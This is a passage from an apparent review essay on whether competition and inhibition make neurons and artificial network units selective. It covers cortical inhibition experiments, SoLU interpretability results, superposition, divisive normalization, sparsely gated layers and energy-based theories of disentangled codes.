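A concept cell, by contrast, suits a memory system that has to link things quickly. Connecting a person to a place takes only new connections between two small groups of cells, and these groups overlap so little with others that the new link disturbs few old ones. The dual-feature neurons in V1 and V4 lie somewhere between the two types, and Karantzas and colleagues compare them to mixed selectivity. Each type suits a different job, but both occur in brain areas full of inhibitory cells, so competition alone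 can't determine whether neurons end up with one nameable preference.

### Which neurons and which images

Electrode recordings are biased toward responsive neurons, because an electrode only detects a neuron that fires, and researchers advancing it through the cortex are likely to stop when they hear a cell respond to something on the screen. Tang and colleagues point out that the cells in the upper layers of V1 are also small and densely packed, which makes it hard to isolate one for hours. Barth and Poulet report in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* that, when measured with imaging and other less biased methods, a minority of neurons produce most of the impulses. Earlier work may therefore have missed many nearly silent neurons and underestimated population sparseness.

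Other choices also affect the result, but in less obvious directions. The kind of imaging Tang and colleagues used detects increases in firing better than decreases, so it would tend to miss the suppressive half of a dual-feature neuron's selectivity. They also imaged one shallow layer, while the probes in the other study passed through the depth of the cortex. Karantzas and colleagues dropped almost half of their V4 neurons because the twins predicted their responses poorly, and nobody knows what those neurons were selective for. This filter does not seem to have favoured sparse or non-sparse cells much, since prediction accuracy correlated only weakly with skewness.

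A neuron can also appear selective when it is merely unreliable. *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse* (Buchan, 2019) lists trial-to-trial variability, brain state and anaesthesia among the things that can make activity look sparse. Suppose each of 100 neurons has a 5% chance of firing whenever any image appears. About five will fire each time, which looks like a sparse code, but no neuron prefers any image, and a different set will fire on the next showing. Averaging over many repeats would reveal this, but many imaging experiments have only a few, which makes it harder to tell.

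Sparseness also depends on the animal's behaviour. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* found that V1 cells respond more sparsely to image patches that the eyes land on during active looking than to images flashed in front of the animal. Vinje and Gallant had seen a hint of this in 11 neurons. Given all this, it is not surprising that estimates of sparseness in the visual system still vary widely, as *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* reported in 2026. In all of them, only a fraction of the neurons in a visual area represent any one stimulus.

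### Blocking inhibition in cat V1

Removing inhibition is a more direct test of whether it makes neurons selective. In *The contribution of inhibitory mechanisms to the receptive field properties of neurones in the striate cortex of the cat* (1975), Sillito released bicuculline, a drug that blocks GABA-A receptors, through a fine pipette next to the V1 neuron he was recording. Some neurons lost much of their preference for one angle. He and his colleagues later found that a stronger blockade removed this preference in many neurons that had kept it under the drug. It looked as though a V1 neuron receives excitation at every angle, and inhibition from cells with other preferences makes it selective.

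But blocking inhibition could weaken a neuron's preference even if the inhibition were the same at every angle. Suppose that, with inhibition intact, a grating at the preferred angle raises a neuron's voltage by 10 units, one at 45 degrees raises it by 7, and a perpendicular one by 4. The neuron fires in proportion to how far the voltage exceeds 6 units, so its responses are 4, 1 and 0. If the inhibition had been lowering the voltage by 3 units at every angle, blocking it raises the voltages to 13, 10 and 7 and the responses to 7, 4 and 1. The Treves-Rolls measure, which is higher for less selective neurons, rises from 0.49 to 0.73.

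Physiologists call this the iceberg effect, because the threshold hides the lower part of the tuning curve and inhibition sets how much is hidden. In this example, inhibition makes the neuron more selective, which supports the argument from biology because that argument depends on inhibition having some effect. The neuron's preference for one angle, however, comes from the excitation.

Two later experiments in cats favour this milder role. Nelson, Toth, Sheth and Sur (1994), in *Orientation selectivity of cortical neurons during intracellular blockade of inhibition*, blocked inhibition from inside one neuron at a time, so the rest of the network stayed normal. The neurons kept their orientation preference. This suggests that part of Sillito's result came from the drug's effect on the surrounding cells, which would also have fired more and excited the recorded neuron more. Katzner, Busse and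 Carandini (2011), in *GABAA inhibition controls response gain in visual cortex*, used the more specific drug gabazine. Responses rose, in some neurons severalfold, while orientation selectivity fell only slightly. They concluded that this inhibition mainly controls how strongly neurons respond.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed in 1962 that a V1 neuron prefers edges at a particular angle because it receives input from relay cells whose receptive fields lie in a row, so an edge along the row excites all of them at once. Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996), in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex*, tested this by cooling V1 until its neurons almost stopped firing. The relay cells could still excite the neuron under study, but other cortical neurons could no longer excite or inhibit it. The remaining excitation was tuned to angle about as narrowly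 as before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition between cortical neurons creates the tuning.

Contrast used to be the main difficulty for this account. Doubling the voltages in the example, as a higher contrast might, gives 20, 14 and 8, and the responses become 14, 8 and 2. The neuron becomes less selective, whereas real tuning curves keep their shape as contrast rises. For a long time this was the best argument that inhibition had to be involved. Random voltage fluctuations, which shrink at high contrast, could explain the constant shape without inhibition, because at low contrast they carry some weak responses over the threshold and so widen the curve. Inhibition may still contribute, but the constant shape doesn't prove that it does.

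### Switching interneurons on with light

Drugs block inhibition from every kind of interneuron at once, but optogenetics, which uses light to control cells, lets researchers turn a single type up or down. In 2012, three groups did this in mouse V1 and got different results. Lee and colleagues found that activating parvalbumin cells made nearby neurons more selective for angle and made the mice better at telling angles apart (*Activation of specific interneurons improves V1 feature selectivity and visual perception*). Activating somatostatin cells had a weaker effect. Wilson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with somatostatin cells sharpening the tuning and parvalbumin cells scaling responses down without changing it (*Division and subtraction by distinct cortical inhibitory networks in vivo*). Atallah and colleagues turned parvalbumin cells both up and down, which changed firing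 rates a great deal but tuning only modestly (*Parvalbumin-expressing interneurons linearly transform cortical responses to visual stimuli*).

The disagreement matters because subtraction can make a neuron more selective, whereas dividing its responses by the same number at every angle does not. The groups argued about this in print in 2014, and the difference seems to come partly from how strongly and for how long the light drove the interneurons. The same cell may subtract under one protocol and divide under another, so it is risky to say that parvalbumin or somatostatin cells have a single effect. Forcing interneurons to fire shows that extra inhibition can sharpen tuning, but it may produce more inhibition than they ever deliver when a mouse simply looks at something. Reducing their activity is a fairer test of what inhibition normally does, and when Atallah and colleagues did this, the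 changes in tuning were small.

So the second premise is only partly true in V1. The evidence that inhibition creates a neuron's preference is weak, but inhibition can narrow a preference that the neuron's excitatory input already supplies, and suppression from the surround narrows it further when an animal looks at a whole scene.

### Silent neurons in the whisker cortex

Inhibition may have more influence on which neurons respond at all. Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024), in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, studied the whisker area of mouse cortex. The mice felt vibrations on both sides of the face and licked left or right to report which was stronger. About 14% of the imaged neurons preferred vibrations on one side and 14% preferred the other. The remaining 72% did not respond reliably to any of the vibrations.

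Gauld and colleagues then used a laser to activate groups of up to 30 neurons during the task. The more neurons they activated, the more the mice's choices shifted, and most of this effect came from neurons that normally had no part in the task. Activating neurons during a vibration also showed that the vibration triggers strong inhibition, which suppresses these uninvolved neurons more than the others.

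This inhibition makes the population sparser by keeping unselective neurons quiet, not by making them selective. Either mechanism would raise the share of selective cells among the active ones. The unselective neurons might also prefer something the task didn't test, such as a texture or a particular whisker movement. The experiment added activity rather than removing inhibition, so it doesn't show how many of these neurons would respond to an ordinary vibration without the inhibition.

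### One neuron that keeps a code sparse

The cleanest experiment on removing inhibition comes from the fruit fly. On each side of its brain, about 2,000 Kenyon cells represent smells in the mushroom body, where flies store memories of odours. A single large inhibitory neuron on each side, called APL, receives input from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them. This is about as close to blanket inhibition as a nervous system gets, and closer to the softmax in SoLU than anything in mouse V1.

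In *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination*, Lin and colleagues (2014) stopped APL from inhibiting the Kenyon cells. More cells then responded to each odour, and the groups responding to different odours overlapped more. If more cells respond to the average odour, the average cell must respond to more odours, by the same counting argument that links the two percentages in monkey V1. So the inhibition kept individual cells selective as well as the population sparse. Without it, flies could no longer learn to tell similar odours apart, though they could still learn to distinguish very different ones.

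Even in the fly, inhibition only partly explains why Kenyon cells are selective. Each cell takes input from a handful of relay neurons and fires only when several are active together, so its threshold contributes too. Flies also have no cortex, and their use of one shared inhibitory neuron is no evidence that mammals do the same.

Competition makes Kenyon cells selective, but the odours a cell responds to may have nothing in common that anyone could identify. As far as anatomists can tell, which relay neurons connect to a given Kenyon cell is largely a matter of chance, and differs from fly to fly. A cell may respond to two odours out of a hundred because both happen to activate its particular inputs.

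## What happened when competition was built into artificial networks

The last premise of the argument from biology is that competition will have the same effect in a trained network as in cortex. Most researchers who have built competition into artificial networks measured accuracy, resistance to noise or average sparseness. The SoLU study comes closest to testing the premise, because people examined its units one at a time and tried to identify what each responded to.

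### Judging units blind

Elhage and colleagues trained language models in pairs, each made up of an ordinary transformer and one that differed only in using SoLU followed by a LayerNorm as its activation function. The models ranged from one layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

The test covered 60 randomly chosen units from each model in the pairs with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. For each unit, a judge read about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, in which the unit was strongly active, with red shading to show how active it was on each token. The judge had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, accounted for at least 80% of the strongest activations.

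The judges did not know which model a unit came from, but they were three members of the team and knew what SoLU does to activations. If SoLU's sparser shading looked different, they could sometimes have guessed the model.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the judges marked about 35% of ordinary units and about 60% of SoLU units as interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 units per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The 25-point gain in the smaller models is nearly three times that and recurred in four pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gain at 64 layers is five units, 25 against 20, and could easily be chance.

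Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank. Units in the largest models may represent more sophisticated concepts that judges can't recognize in two minutes, and the researchers thought the 64-layer units seemed more sophisticated. Something about training very deep models could also weaken SoLU's effect. They note that the gain was still strong at 12 billion parameters, so a result from small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

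The team also explored the SoLU models informally and found units that responded to quite specific inputs. Three early units responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. A unit in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. A unit in the last layer of one model responded to the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers".

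For one unit in the one-layer model, the team had a second line of evidence that did not depend on anyone's impression of highlighted text. The unit responded to text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Units in a one-layer model affect the predicted next token directly, so the team could calculate which tokens this one favored. It raised the probability of mixed-case fragments like those in base64 and lowered the probability of common English words.

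They had found few such units in ordinary models, and had made almost no progress on the early layers despite much effort. But they made no systematic comparison in this part of the work, and they were not very confident in their reading of most individual units.

### What the softmax contributed

SoLU models differ from ordinary ones in both the softmax and the extra LayerNorm, so the team also trained a 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm. Judges marked a share of its units interpretable that was about halfway between the shares for the ordinary and SoLU models, about 12 percentage points from each. That difference is not much larger than the standard error, so the LayerNorm alone could account for almost none of the gain in interpretability or almost all of it.

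Even the gain that SoLU itself adds may not come from competition. The LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator, so during training the units interacted only through the LayerNorm, as they did in the control model.

A direct test would be to show judges the same trained network with and without the denominator. If they found its units equally interpretable both ways, the interpretability would come from the remaining parts, the LayerNorm and the steep function $x e^x$. Elhage and colleagues report no such comparison.

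SoLU without the LayerNorm is a better test of competition because nothing cancels the softmax's denominator. In preliminary experiments, the units of these models seemed much more interpretable. But the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. The team gives no blind ratings for models without the LayerNorm, so the evidence on interpretability is weakest for the models in which the softmax actually made units compete.

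Adding the LayerNorm recovered the lost performance. At every size, SoLU models predicted text as well as ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large, and the 50-billion-parameter model matched one 1.01 times as large. The SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but showed no consistent advantage or disadvantage across tasks.

### Features hidden in small activations

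Elhage and colleagues first added the LayerNorm because they thought it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later suspected that it also allowed superposition to return. The table shows how this could happen with four units, using one feature that has a unit to itself, another that is spread over all four, and the two together.

| Features present | Drives | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
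|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Spread | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Both | 5, −1, 1, −1 | 4.89, −0.002, 0.02, −0.002 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58 |

Researchers read the activations before the LayerNorm, where the spread feature's peak is about a ninth as high as the concentrated feature's. The LayerNorm then rescales both vectors to the same length, so the rest of the network receives the spread feature at full strength. But when both features are present, the concentrated one almost erases the spread one.

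Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU models contain some features that are aligned with single units and others that are not. The aligned features dominate the activations whenever any of them is present. The others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present, because the LayerNorm then amplifies the activations that the softmax shrank.

To check this, they compared the text that activates a unit before and after the LayerNorm, at every level of activation. They had the strong impression that units that seemed interpretable had many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm, especially at low activations. One member of the team then studied a unit that responded to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were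 much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

He checked only one unit, informally, and knew which examples came from which side of the LayerNorm. But the amplification follows from arithmetic, so the only open question is whether training makes use of it. His result suggests that it does, at least for this unit.

The hypothesis may also help explain a disagreement among the judges. One marked only about 20% of ordinary units interpretable and the other two about 40%, but all three marked about 60% of SoLU units. The stricter judge seemed less willing to ignore weak activations that did not fit a pattern. SoLU makes weak activations weaker before the judges see them, so part of this judge's larger gain may come from SoLU hiding mismatches rather than removing them.

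The models regained their performance when they could represent overlapping features again, which Elhage and colleagues call the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. But they originally added the LayerNorm to give the activations a better scale, and this could also have improved training. They believe superposition accounts for at least part of the recovery.

If Elhage and colleagues are right, SoLU makes some features easier to find and others harder. A researcher who looked only at SoLU activations could conclude that the easily found features were the only ones in the model. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they understood many more features than before.

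### Doubts about the strongest examples

The researchers tested whether a unit was monosemantic by looking at the examples that activated it most strongly. These examples show only whether the unit responds to one feature when it is very active. The researchers had hoped that this would predict how the unit behaves in general, but experiments after publication made them doubt it, particularly for models designed to make strong activations monosemantic. They now think this measure is probably a poor guide for anyone designing networks with monosemantic units.

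The "left" and "right" unit passes the test if its 20 strongest passages all contain those words, whatever it responds to at lower levels. SoLU favors concentrated activity, so it is likely to make a unit's strongest responses more consistent, and those are the ones the test examines. The judges also saw few examples where the unit was inactive, so a unit that responds to only some phrases about music would look the same to them as one that responds to all such phrases.

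Their follow-up paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, examines examples from the whole range of activation. It also deals with superposition after training, whereas in 2022 Elhage and colleagues chose to train models with less superposition because they expected that to be easier. Most interpretability research has also dealt with superposition after training, using sparse autoencoders and similar tools. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) notes that these tools take a lot of compute to train, often imitate the original model imperfectly, and sometimes learn features that nobody can interpret. He writes that it has been hard to replace them with changes to the original model's design, because such changes usually worsen its performance or make it harder to scale up.

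### Divisive normalization in image classifiers

Outside language models, the most familiar form of competition is a normalization step. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, local response normalization divided each unit's activity by that of its neighbours. Cohen and Gilmore trace this method to divisive normalization in the brain. Researchers have mostly judged such layers by how well the network performs, which doesn't show what individual units respond to.

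In *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) argued that ordinary training gives no insight into the features a network extracts or control over them. To address this, they rebuilt the first six blocks of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, so that a few units would respond strongly and the rest hardly at all. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

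At each position in the image, a block applies $N$ filters and divides every filter's output $y_k$ by the same number:

$$z_k = \frac{y_k}{\sigma M_{\max} + (1 - \sigma) M}$$

Here $M$ is the average output of all the filters at that position, $M_{\max}$ is the largest such average anywhere in the image, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Each filter then keeps its strongest 20% of outputs in each image and sets the rest to zero. An extra term in the training loss rewards strong outputs from the top 10% of filters at each position and penalizes the others.

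Cekic and colleagues measured sparseness by dividing the sum of the filters' outputs by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio ranks populations in the same order as the Treves-Rolls measure. Divisive normalization divides all filters at one position by the same number, so it can change the ratio only through the threshold that follows it and the weights the network learns.

But the division can change where in an image a filter responds. Suppose a filter outputs 4 at a crowded position, where the average is 4, and 2 at a quiet one, where the average is 1. If 4 is the highest average in the image, the divisors are 4 and 1.3, and the outputs become 1 and 1.54. The threshold now favors the quiet position, where the filter stands out from the others, even though its own drive is larger at the crowded one. The biological argument depends on this kind of competition, in which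 the activity of other units affects which inputs a unit responds to.

The rebuilt network had sparser activations than the ordinary one in all six blocks. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.5% to 87.3%, but on images with strong random noise it rose from 26.6% to 64.0%. Cekic and colleagues also removed each component in turn.

| Network | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% |
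| Full design | 87.3% | 64.0% |
| Batch normalization instead of divisive | 90.4% | 46.7% |
| No threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% |
| No extra training cost | 89.7% | 50.4% |

Batch normalization, the usual alternative to divisive normalization, rescales each filter's outputs by their statistics over many images. Using it instead lowers accuracy on noisy images by 17 points. Removing the threshold lowers accuracy by about 26 points, even though the threshold compares each filter's outputs only with the same filter's outputs elsewhere in the image.

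Cekic and colleagues did not examine what individual filters represented. The threshold may even make filters harder to interpret, because it keeps each filter's strongest fifth of positions in every image. A filter for wheels would therefore also respond to the most wheel-like parts of a photograph of a frog, unless its drive there was zero or below.

### A small network with seven biological mechanisms

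Leon measured how selective units became with his network's mechanisms on or off. One of these mechanisms is lateral inhibition, which subtracts a fraction of the other units' average activity. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. In one task, each input is a point near one of four clusters, two per class, and the network has to learn the arrangement from 200 noisy examples.

His specialization score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all four clusters and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit with average responses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 to the clusters scores 0.125. A unit with 88% of its activity in one cluster and the rest in another scores about 0.74.

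With every mechanism off, the units' average specialization score was about 0.105, and the network memorized its training examples but never classified new ones perfectly. Turning on lateral inhibition alone did not change that. With every mechanism on, the average score was about 0.72, and the network eventually classified every new example correctly. Removing only lateral inhibition from the full set left the score about the same, at 0.745, and the network still learned the rule.

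Homeostasis was the mechanism that mattered. It slowly raises the threshold of units that are active too often and lowers the threshold of units that are rarely active, with a target of activity on 12% of examples. With everything except homeostasis switched on, the score was 0.116, barely higher than the unmodified network's.

In the unmodified network, an average unit was active on about 80% of examples. Each of the four clusters supplies about a quarter of the examples, so such a unit must respond to examples from all four. A unit active on 12% of examples can respond to only about half of one cluster and to nothing in the others. Homeostasis therefore makes selectivity possible by controlling each unit's own rate of activity, without any unit suppressing another.

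Leon's lateral inhibition was weak and acted equally on the whole layer, so a stronger or more selective version might have more effect. But in this network, units became selective without competition, and adding competition did not make them selective when homeostasis was absent.

Another of Leon's tasks shows why selectivity for classes is a limited measure. The input is a list of 40 signs, each +1 or −1, and the class is the product of the first three. A unit that is active only when the first two signs are both +1 responds to a quarter of all inputs, and its behavior is easy to describe. But the third sign is as likely to be positive as negative, so the unit responds equally often to both classes and scores zero on class selectivity.

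The networks that solved this task behaved in much the same way. The configuration that learned fastest had no lateral inhibition. In it, 83% of units never responded, and about seven units were enough to reproduce the network's decisions on its training examples. On average, the units that did respond had only about 57% of their activity in their preferred class, where 50% would mean no preference. Leon's scores are averages over the whole layer, so they measure how specialized its units were but not what any one unit represents.

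### Saliency in ConwayNet

Cohen and Gilmore's lateral inhibition works differently from the cortical kind. They arrange the units of a layer on a grid like the pixels of an image, and a fixed rule adjusts each unit according to how active the eight neighbouring positions are in the layer's input. Leaving out a normalizing step, a unit with output $z$ between −1 and 1 becomes

$$y = (S - B)\,z + (S + B - 1)$$

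where $S$ and $B$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the neighbourhood. When about three of the eight neighbours are on, $S$ is near 1 and $B$ near 0, so the unit keeps its output. When about five are on, the values swap and the output reverses, which turns an inactive unit on. In most other cases both values are low and the unit switches off. Units in the same layer never suppress one another, because the rule reads only the layer below.

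Cohen and Gilmore's evidence on interpretability is mainly saliency maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's score for the correct answer. In convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, saliency per pixel was 4 to 14 times higher on the object than on the background. In ordinary networks it was much less concentrated on the object, and on one set of handwritten characters it was higher on the background.

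They caution that saliency measures what a network is sensitive to, which is not the same as what it relies on. Their rule is most sensitive near the edges of pen strokes, so it could produce maps that trace a digit whether or not the network used the digit. To test this, they replaced pixels with random noise and measured accuracy. In the convolutional network with the rule, noise on the digit lowered accuracy to 60.5%, while noise on the same number of background pixels left it at 96.3%, so this network did depend mostly on the digit. In the ordinary network, accuracy was 74.4% with noise on the digit and 67.0% with noise on the background.

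A fully connected network, in which every unit can read the whole image, failed the same test. Noise on the background lowered its accuracy to 79.8%, while noise on the digit lowered it only to 85.3%. When Cohen and Gilmore removed the part of the saliency that passes through the inhibition rule, almost nothing remained. This network's saliency maps look as convincing as the others, but they reflect sensitivity built into the inhibition.

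To test how much the results depended on the Game of Life, they also tried a simpler rule that blends a blurred copy of the input into the output. When the blending was strong enough, the convolutional network resisted noise nearly as well as it did with the full rule, with accuracies of 87% to 91% compared with 92%. An ordinary network reached 76%. The simpler rule did not concentrate saliency on the digit, so that effect seems to come from the full rule, which Cohen has applied to patent.

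The rule also makes units respond more alike. In the fully connected network, each unit's activity had a correlation above 0.5 with that of about 28 other units, compared with about 3 in an ordinary network. More than two thirds of these pairs were within two pixels of each other. In macaque V1, by contrast, suppression from the surround makes neurons' responses less alike.

Similar units did have one benefit for interpretation. In separately trained copies of the fully connected network, the unit at a given position tended to play the same role. When Cohen and Gilmore averaged the weights of five copies, the averaged network still classified 88.8% of test digits correctly, whereas an average of five ordinary networks did no better than guessing. They therefore learned where each unit sits and which others it resembles, but they did not try to name the feature it represents.

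### Sparsely gated units in language models

Schug's 2026 design brings strong competition back to language models. In each layer, a separate gating network gives every unit a score. Only the eight units with the highest scores contribute to the output, and several such groups work in parallel. For an input vector $z$, the output of one group is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{top } 8} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}} \left(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z\right)$$

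Here $g_i$ is the unit's score, $w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z$ is its drive, and $w_i^{\text{out}}$ is the vector it adds to the output. Apart from the selection, the formula contains no activation function.

In SoLU, a unit is selected because its own drive is large. In Schug's layer, a unit with a large drive stays inactive if the gating network gives it a low score, and a selected unit may have a negative drive. A description of such a unit must therefore include both which inputs select it and how its drive varies among those inputs.

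This competition did not seem to reduce performance. Schug compared models trained with the same number of arithmetic operations and scored them by perplexity. A perplexity of 18 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. His layer was at least competitive with ordinary MLP layers and other designs across a range of training budgets. Adding an activation function to the units made it worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Models trained with the same number of operations can still differ in training time, because current hardware works faster when every unit is active.

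SoLU alone made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller. The superposition hypothesis suggests one reason Schug's layer differs. A layer with few units loses a lot if each must represent only one feature. In Schug's layer, adding units takes little computation, because only eight in each group are active at once. In his largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers. With so many units, fewer features may have to share a unit, though Schug did not test this.

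The rule guarantees that the average unit is selective. In a group of 10,000 units, the average unit would be active on 0.08% of tokens. This would be true even if the gating network chose units at random, so the figure does not show that the tokens that activate a unit have anything in common.

Schug looked for meaning in combinations of units instead. He trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and recorded which units the gating network selected for each token, and with what scores. The network often selected similar combinations for similar tokens. Names of characters clustered near pronouns, and forms of the verb "to be" grouped together. In one new sentence, the recorded combinations most similar to the one for "dog" included some for other animals, but those nearest to the one for "wore" were distant and had no obvious connection to the word.

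Schug then tested whether these combinations affect the model's predictions. The stories describe certain nouns in characteristic ways; turtles, for example, are slow. He gave the model a prompt such as "The turtle was", but replaced its selected units and their scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective, but only moderately. The effect was larger when he made the replacement at the noun than at the word just before the prediction, which suggests that the model retrieves such facts as soon as it processes the noun.

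These experiments show that the combination of selected units is meaningful and has some influence on what the model does. But a combination can be meaningful even if each of its units also takes part in many unrelated ones. Schug did not describe what any single unit responds to, and he considers testing larger models an important next step.

The closest result to a test of single units comes from Herbst and colleagues, as cited by Schug. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. As the models became more sparsely activated, the units inside the experts tended to become less polysemantic. This would be expected if competition makes units interpretable, but it could also happen if the sparser models had more units to divide their features among. A test of competition would have to keep the number of units fixed.

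## Differences between cortex and artificial networks that bear on the analogy

The comparison with cortex has the same problem as Herbst and colleagues' result, because cortex has competition but also differs from artificial networks in other ways that affect selectivity. Premise 4, that competition will have the same effect in a trained network as in cortex, is plausible only to the extent that the two are alike in those other ways.

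### The number of units

A macaque's V1 has more than a hundred million neurons in each hemisphere, and its main input comes from one or two million relay cells. The MLP layer of a transformer is usually only four times as wide as its input. In the largest version of GPT-2, the input vector has 1,600 entries and the layer has 6,400 units.

A shortage of units favors superposition. Suppose a layer has four units and six features to represent, with only one feature present at a time. If each unit represents one feature, two features are left out, and the layer fails on a third of its inputs if all six are equally common. The network can instead give each feature its own pair of units, since four units form six pairs. To detect the feature assigned to units 1 and 2, a later unit adds their activities, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. Its output is 1 when both units are active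 and 0 for the other five pairs. This code makes no errors, and each unit responds to three unrelated features.

The pair code becomes ambiguous when features coincide. If the feature for units 1 and 2 appears together with the one for units 3 and 4, all four units are active, and all six features represented by pairs of those units seem to be present. This matters little if coincidences are rare. With 6,400 units, more than 20 million pairs are available to represent features.

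An activation function can change how well this sharing works, but it can't add units. Strict winner-take-all rules out the pair code, and the layer then loses a third of the features. A top-k function with $k = 2$ leaves the pair code intact. SoLU falls between the two. A feature with its own unit and a drive of 4 produces an output of 3.79. A feature spread over two units with drives of 2.83 each has an input vector of the same length, but its outputs are 1.34 each, so its output vector is half as long. Larger weights in the next matrix or LayerNorm's rescaling can make up for this. The network can therefore have one feature per unit only by giving up features, and training will favor keeping those features whenever they help the network predict text.

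The fruit fly's Kenyon cells, which gave the clearest evidence that inhibition keeps cells selective, also far outnumber the roughly 50 types of relay neuron that send them input.

The ratio of cells to inputs is a rough guide, since the relevant quantity is the number of features, which nobody knows for either system. V1 uses many of its neurons to repeat the same set of edge angles across the visual field. An MLP layer's input may already hold features in superposition, so its 1,600 entries could carry far more than 1,600 features. Despite cortex's size, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* suggests that two-sided neurons reduce the number of cells an area needs. Still, the difference in numbers weakens premise 4 for an ordinary MLP layer. It matters less for designs like Schug's, which can have many more units because few of them are active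 at once.

### A floor at zero and a price for firing

A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, and every impulse uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) argues that these two facts can be enough to make each neuron represent a single factor, even if no neuron suppresses another. A factor here is one independently varying property of the situation, such as an animal's position.

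Take two factors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, that vary independently between −1 and 1 and average zero. One possible code gives each factor its own neuron, with a baseline of 1 to keep the rate from going negative:

$$z_1 = e_1 + 1, \qquad z_2 = e_2 + 1$$

Another code mixes them:

$$z_1 = 0.8\,e_1 - 0.6\,e_2 + b, \qquad z_2 = 0.6\,e_1 + 0.8\,e_2 + b$$

The mixed code is a rotation of the separate one, so it carries the same information and its rates vary by the same total amount. But because the factors are independent, $e_1$ will sometimes be −1 while $e_2$ is 1. The weighted sum in $z_1$ is then −1.4, so $b$ has to be 1.4.

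Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the average of the squared firing rate, which equals the variance of the rate plus the square of its average. If both factors are uniformly distributed, the variances add 0.67 in either code. The baselines add 2 in the separate code and 3.92 in the mixed one, so the totals are 2.67 and 4.59. For any number of neurons and factors, the energy is

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right) C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|$$

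Here $M_{jk}$ is the weight of factor $k$ in neuron $j$, and each factor has variance $\sigma^2$ and ranges from $-a$ to $a$. The total variance $C$ is held fixed, because otherwise the expression would be smallest when no neuron responded. Fixing $C$ makes the first term the same for every code, and the last term is zero only if no neuron mixes factors.

A second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and must reproduce those mixtures exactly. In the most efficient linear code, each neuron again represents at most one factor, although several neurons may represent the same one. This theorem has stricter conditions. Each factor must affect the data with equal strength and in a direction at right angles to the others, and the size of the readout weights must be fixed.

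In simulations with six independent factors, small networks learned a separate group of units for each factor only when Whittington and colleagues imposed nonnegativity and penalized both activity and weights. Penalties that favored sparseness did not separate the factors, so the researchers attribute the benefit of ReLU units to nonnegativity, not sparseness. When the input was a nonlinear function of the factors, the early layers still mixed them and only the later layers separated them.

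### Factors that never reach their extremes together

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that modularity depends on whether the factors reach their extreme values together, so the theory doesn't need the strict condition that they be independent. Suppose the two factors still range from −1 to 1, but their sizes never add up to more than 1.2. The combination of −1 and 1 that required a baseline of 1.4 for the mixed code no longer occurs. The lowest weighted sum is now −0.92, when one factor is at its extreme and the other has a size of 0.2.

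| Combinations that occur | Baseline, separate code | Energy of baselines | Baseline, mixed code | Energy of baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | 2.00 | 1.4 | 3.92 |
| Sizes add up to 1.2 at most | 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.69 |

With the corners missing, the mixed code uses less energy. Dorrell and colleagues give an exact test for linear codes with more neurons than factors. For two uncorrelated factors whose lowest value is −1, the test plots every combination that occurs and draws the tightest outline without dents around the points. The code that uses the least energy separates the factors if and only if this outline contains the circle of radius 1. In the example, the trimmed corners lie only 0.85 from the center, so they cut into the circle. If the factors are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

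The test is so sensitive that removing a single data point switched the best code from separate to mixed. This is partly because perfect reconstruction is required, which makes a very rare combination count as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare combinations.

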